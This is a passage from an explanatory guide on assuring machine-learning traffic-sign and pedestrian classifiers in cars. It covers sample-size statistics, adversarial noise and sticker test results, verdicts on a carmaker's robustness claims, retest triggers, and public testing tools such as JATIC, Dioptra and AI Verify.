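The safeguard reduced false alarms but increased the number of missed pedestrians. Borg and colleagues checked children separately, as the most difficult group, and found that the results for them were also within the limits. But they do not discuss a problem in their results for men. The second network raised the number of missed men from 54 to 2,600, while missed women rose only from 74 to 87. All the extra misses were within 50 metres. If men appear in about a third of the pictures at that distance, as they do overall, the system misses roughly 8% of them, above the 7% limit. The cause may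 be a single simulated figure that the second network rejects, but the case should have included an explanation.

The SMIRK case also makes no claim about attackers, because the draft safety standard it follows excludes them. AMLAS includes security requirements only if they affect safety, as they would for stop-sign recognition. A complete AMLAS case may therefore not cover attacks, so a buyer should check.

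### How much a sample can show

Suppose the carmaker runs $n$ independent trials and sees no failures. The largest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give this result 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 trials, the limit is about 0.1%. If the carmaker's fleet passes a million stop signs a day, a failure rate at that limit would mean about 1,000 failures a day.

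Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody in a drug trial suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no harm doesn't prove there is none, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. For an attack test, the equivalent question is how strong the attack was. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If the 3,000 signs are spread evenly over 43 types, there are about 70 of each, and the limit for any one type is about 4%.

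The rule holds only for inputs drawn the same way as those in the trials, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Suppose one sticker design in 10,000 fools the classifier. A test with 3,000 random designs has a 74% chance of finding no failures. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can try 100,000 designs privately, will almost certainly find one that works, and can then use it repeatedly.

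The trials must also be independent, which video frames of one sign are not. In the training set of the German road-sign pictures that Berghoff and colleagues used, for example, each physical sign appears in 30 pictures, according to the *GTSRB dataset* page. At the same rate, the 12,630 test pictures would show only 421 signs, or about ten of each type. Even a perfect score on ten stop signs would show, with 95% confidence, only that the classifier can read at least 74% of stop signs, so this test set is too small to support a 98% claim about them.

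Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size. With $m$ pictures of each sign, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar the results for one sign are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 12,630 pictures contain as much information as 815 independent ones. Estimating $\rho$ requires knowing which pictures show the same sign, but *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023) notes that the test set doesn't preserve the order of the frames. The carmaker should record a sign's identity with every picture it collects.

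### The verdict on the traffic-sign claims

Suppose the carmaker is considering the two classifiers from the German study. Berghoff and colleagues scored each classifier only on pictures it gets right when they are unaltered, so the carmaker has to multiply each score by the clean accuracy to get a share of all pictures. For the pre-trained classifier, a score of 98.8% under noise becomes 97.8% of all pictures. The margins below are for 95% confidence and are calculated cautiously, with each of the 421 signs counted as one observation.

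| Claim | Nearest result, self-trained / pre-trained (%) | Margin, in points either way | Assumption | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 98% correct in fog, and in rain with motion blur | Gaussian noise: 93.0 / 97.8 | 2.4 / 1.4 | Noise is a good substitute for fog and rain | Not supported |
| At least 90% withstand changes of 8/255 | L∞: 52.1 / 2.1 | 4.8 / 1.4 | The study allowed no larger changes than the claim does | Fails |
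| At least 90% withstand a sticker on 5% of the sign | One sticker: 32.9 / 26.9 | 4.5 / 4.2 | The study's stickers were no larger than the claim allows | Fails |
| At least 98% correct for as long as the cars are in use | None | Unknown | Future pictures will resemble the test pictures | Untested |

The assumption behind the first claim is false, since training on noise can make a classifier worse in fog. The strongest statement the evidence supports is that, for 97.8% of the test pictures, the testers found no Gaussian noise within their limits that made the pre-trained classifier misclassify them. To make a claim about fog, the carmaker has to run its own test on 1,000 stop signs. With 12 errors, it could claim at least 98% accuracy in simulated fog, with 95% confidence. With 20 errors, the measured accuracy would be 98%, but the carmaker could claim only about 97% at the same confidence.

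For faint changes to every pixel, the strongest supportable claim is that the self-trained classifier withstands the study's L∞ attack on at most about 52% of pictures. "At most" is needed because a stronger attack could lower the figure, which also has a sampling margin. For stickers, the figure is about 33%.

These results do not strictly disprove the carmaker's claims, for two reasons. First, the tests may have used different limits on each change from the carmaker's. Berghoff and colleagues give the exact limits in a separate technical report, and the carmaker must compare them with its own. Second, the scores cover all 43 types of sign. If stop signs made up one picture in 43, the 2.1% of pictures that survived the L∞ attack could in theory all be stop signs, which would mean that about 90% of stop signs survived. This is very unlikely, but the overall scores cannot rule it out, so the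 carmaker needs separate results for stop signs. The carmaker has to prove its claims, so both attack claims fail until it has such evidence.

The verdicts apply to these two classifiers and may not hold for others. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024) found that the small networks researchers usually attack are more vulnerable than general-purpose ones. Results for a competitor's classifier are therefore weak evidence about the carmaker's own.

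For drift, the carmaker can only promise what it will do: "We will check 1,000 pictures of stop signs every month and restrict the function within seven days if we find more than 28 errors." Passing this check doesn't prove 98% accuracy, because after a month with exactly 28 errors, the carmaker can be 95% confident only that accuracy was above about 96%.

### When a claim fails

Suppose the carmaker tests its own stop signs with stickers covering 5% of the sign and finds that the self-trained classifier withstands the stickers on only 33% of the signs. The carmaker then has four options.

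Narrowing the operating domain works for natural conditions that the car can detect. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector designed for daylight, in a car that measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. The approach doesn't work for stickers on signs, because the attacker decides which signs to alter, and excluding altered signs from the claim would leave drivers just as exposed.

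The carmaker can add a safeguard outside the model, such as the map. If the map catches nine out of ten errors, the car still misses nearly 7% of the signs with a harmful sticker. To meet the limit of one in 500 that the carmaker set for fog, the map would have to catch 99.7% of the errors. The car would then depend almost entirely on the map, so the carmaker should build its case around the map and test that instead. Berghoff and colleagues suggest letting a classifier reject pictures when its label cannot be proved stable. This helps only if the car has another way to recognise the sign.

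It can retrain the classifier. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which extends AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error, notes that a failed requirement may send the team back as far as the data stage. The team then needs new verification pictures, because developers who have studied the old failures can fix those particular pictures without improving the classifier in general. The number of attempts matters too. A classifier at exactly 98% passes the fog test by luck about 4% of the time. If the carmaker tests 20 such versions on fresh samples, the chance that at least one passes by luck is

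$$1-0.96^{20}\approx 56\%.$$

The report should therefore list every version tested, and the carmaker should test the winner once more on new pictures.

The last option is not to deploy the classifier. Given the German results, this is the right decision for any function that relies on the classifier to stop the car. Berghoff and colleagues call the use of such brittle models in safety- and security-relevant systems "audacious". The carmaker could still use the classifier to show signs to an attentive driver, but that function would need a new assurance case, including evidence of how drivers react when it shows the wrong sign.

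### Common errors in security claims

A supplier of the pre-trained classifier could truthfully advertise that, of the images it labels correctly, it still labels 98.8% correctly after noise is added. This would not prove that the classifier is secure, because the L∞ attack fools it on nearly all of those images. The supplier could also cite an attack test, since the classifier scored 96.8% when the attacker could change only a few pixels. Summarizing that result as "robust to adversarial attacks" would be misleading. An accurate summary would include the norm, the budget, the attack and the attacker's knowledge, along with the results for other norms and budgets.

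Choosing the threshold after seeing the results can make the same classifier look good. With a pass mark of 95%, it passes six of the nine German tests described earlier and fails the other three badly. An average is no more helpful, because the pre-trained and self-trained classifiers have very different weaknesses but almost the same mean over the nine tests (75% and 74%). A supplier could also quote the noise score of one classifier and the L∞ score of the other as if both came from the same product.

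Developers may also keep old evidence after an update, but even a change outside the main network can invalidate it. In SMIRK, adding the second network raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. If the team had repeated only the false-alarm test, which it wanted to pass, its safety case would have understated the misses by a factor of almost 18.

### When to test again

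The carmaker should write the retest triggers into the assurance case before release. In CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022), the US Defense Department's AI office gives three reasons to keep testing a system in use: developers update the software, data drift lowers performance, and adversaries adapt. The carmaker could use these triggers:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Any change to the network's weights | All tests, with new verification pictures |
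| A new camera, chip or image-processing step | All tests that depend on that part, starting with a comparison on the same signs |
| A new country, type of sign or weather condition | All tests under the added conditions, and a check that the old ones still pass if the network changes |
| A stronger published attack | The attack tests, even if nothing in the car has changed |
| A new map supplier | The test of how many classifier errors the map catches, and the calculation of the pass mark |
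| A lasting change in the pictures | An accuracy audit and the attack tests, on recent pictures |
| A failed assumption in the case | Every test whose result relied on it |

The fourth trigger has no real equivalent for fog. A fog result for an unchanged car remains valid as long as the fog and the roads stay the same, but an attack result can become outdated the day after release if someone publishes a better attack. The carmaker should therefore date its attack claims and assign someone to follow new research. *E-LENS* (2025) makes the broader point that an assurance case needs continual updates as the data and the model's performance change.

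Some failures should lead an organisation to retire a system rather than test it again. A CDAO self-assessment list includes a question about whether the organisation has clear indicators for retiring a system. For the sign reader, one such indicator might be two failed retests in a row.

### Public programmes that combine the tests

The US Defense Department's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) develops software for testing AI models. *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* (Bennet, 2022) reports that the department first asked vendors for tools to test image classification and object detection. JATIC's tools cover all three kinds of failure in the carmaker's claims. OpenTeams describes the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which generates realistic corrupted images, and Dataeval, which compares operational data with training data and checks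 for duplicates and biases. HEART provides a selection of attacks from a larger open-source library. A shared interface called MAITE connects the tools, and NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* explains how to use it to run a model under a range of simulated conditions.

The carmaker could use these tools for much of its test plan, but good results would not be enough to certify the car. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) treats model tests as one of four levels of testing. The other three cover the model within a system, the system on realistic missions against realistic adversaries, and how well the system helps people make decisions. Attack libraries also contain only known attacks, so testing a new defence still requires an attack designed for it.

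Dioptra, from NIST, is a platform for running experiments on AI models. NIST first built it to measure attacks on image classifiers, as SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* reports. It covers altered inputs, poisoned training data and attempts to extract information about the model. NIST's *Why Dioptra* emphasises reproducible experiments and the ease of swapping the dataset, model or test, which would help the carmaker repeat its tests after an update. Healthcare IT News' *NIST unveils new open source platform for AI safety assessments* quotes NIST as saying that users can learn "how often and under what circumstances the system would fail", though this is true only for the attacks and pictures they try. Dioptra measures the loss of performance, but the user must decide how much is acceptable.

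NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is also developing a public dataset and a testbed with difficult and adversarial road conditions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* page. These could be more useful for the sign reader than a general-purpose platform.

Singapore's AI Verify combines technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness with checks on how a company manages its AI. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) explains that the toolkit verifies the performance a company has claimed, and that either the company or an independent assessor can run the assessment. Confirming a claim of 90% accuracy doesn't show that 90% is enough for a car. The toolkit treats the model as a black box, which makes it easy to apply to many products but gives weaker evidence of how the classifier would withstand an attacker who has a copy of it. The Foundation's *How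 it works* adds that users choose which results to include in the report. A buyer should therefore ask who ran the tests and request any results that were left out.
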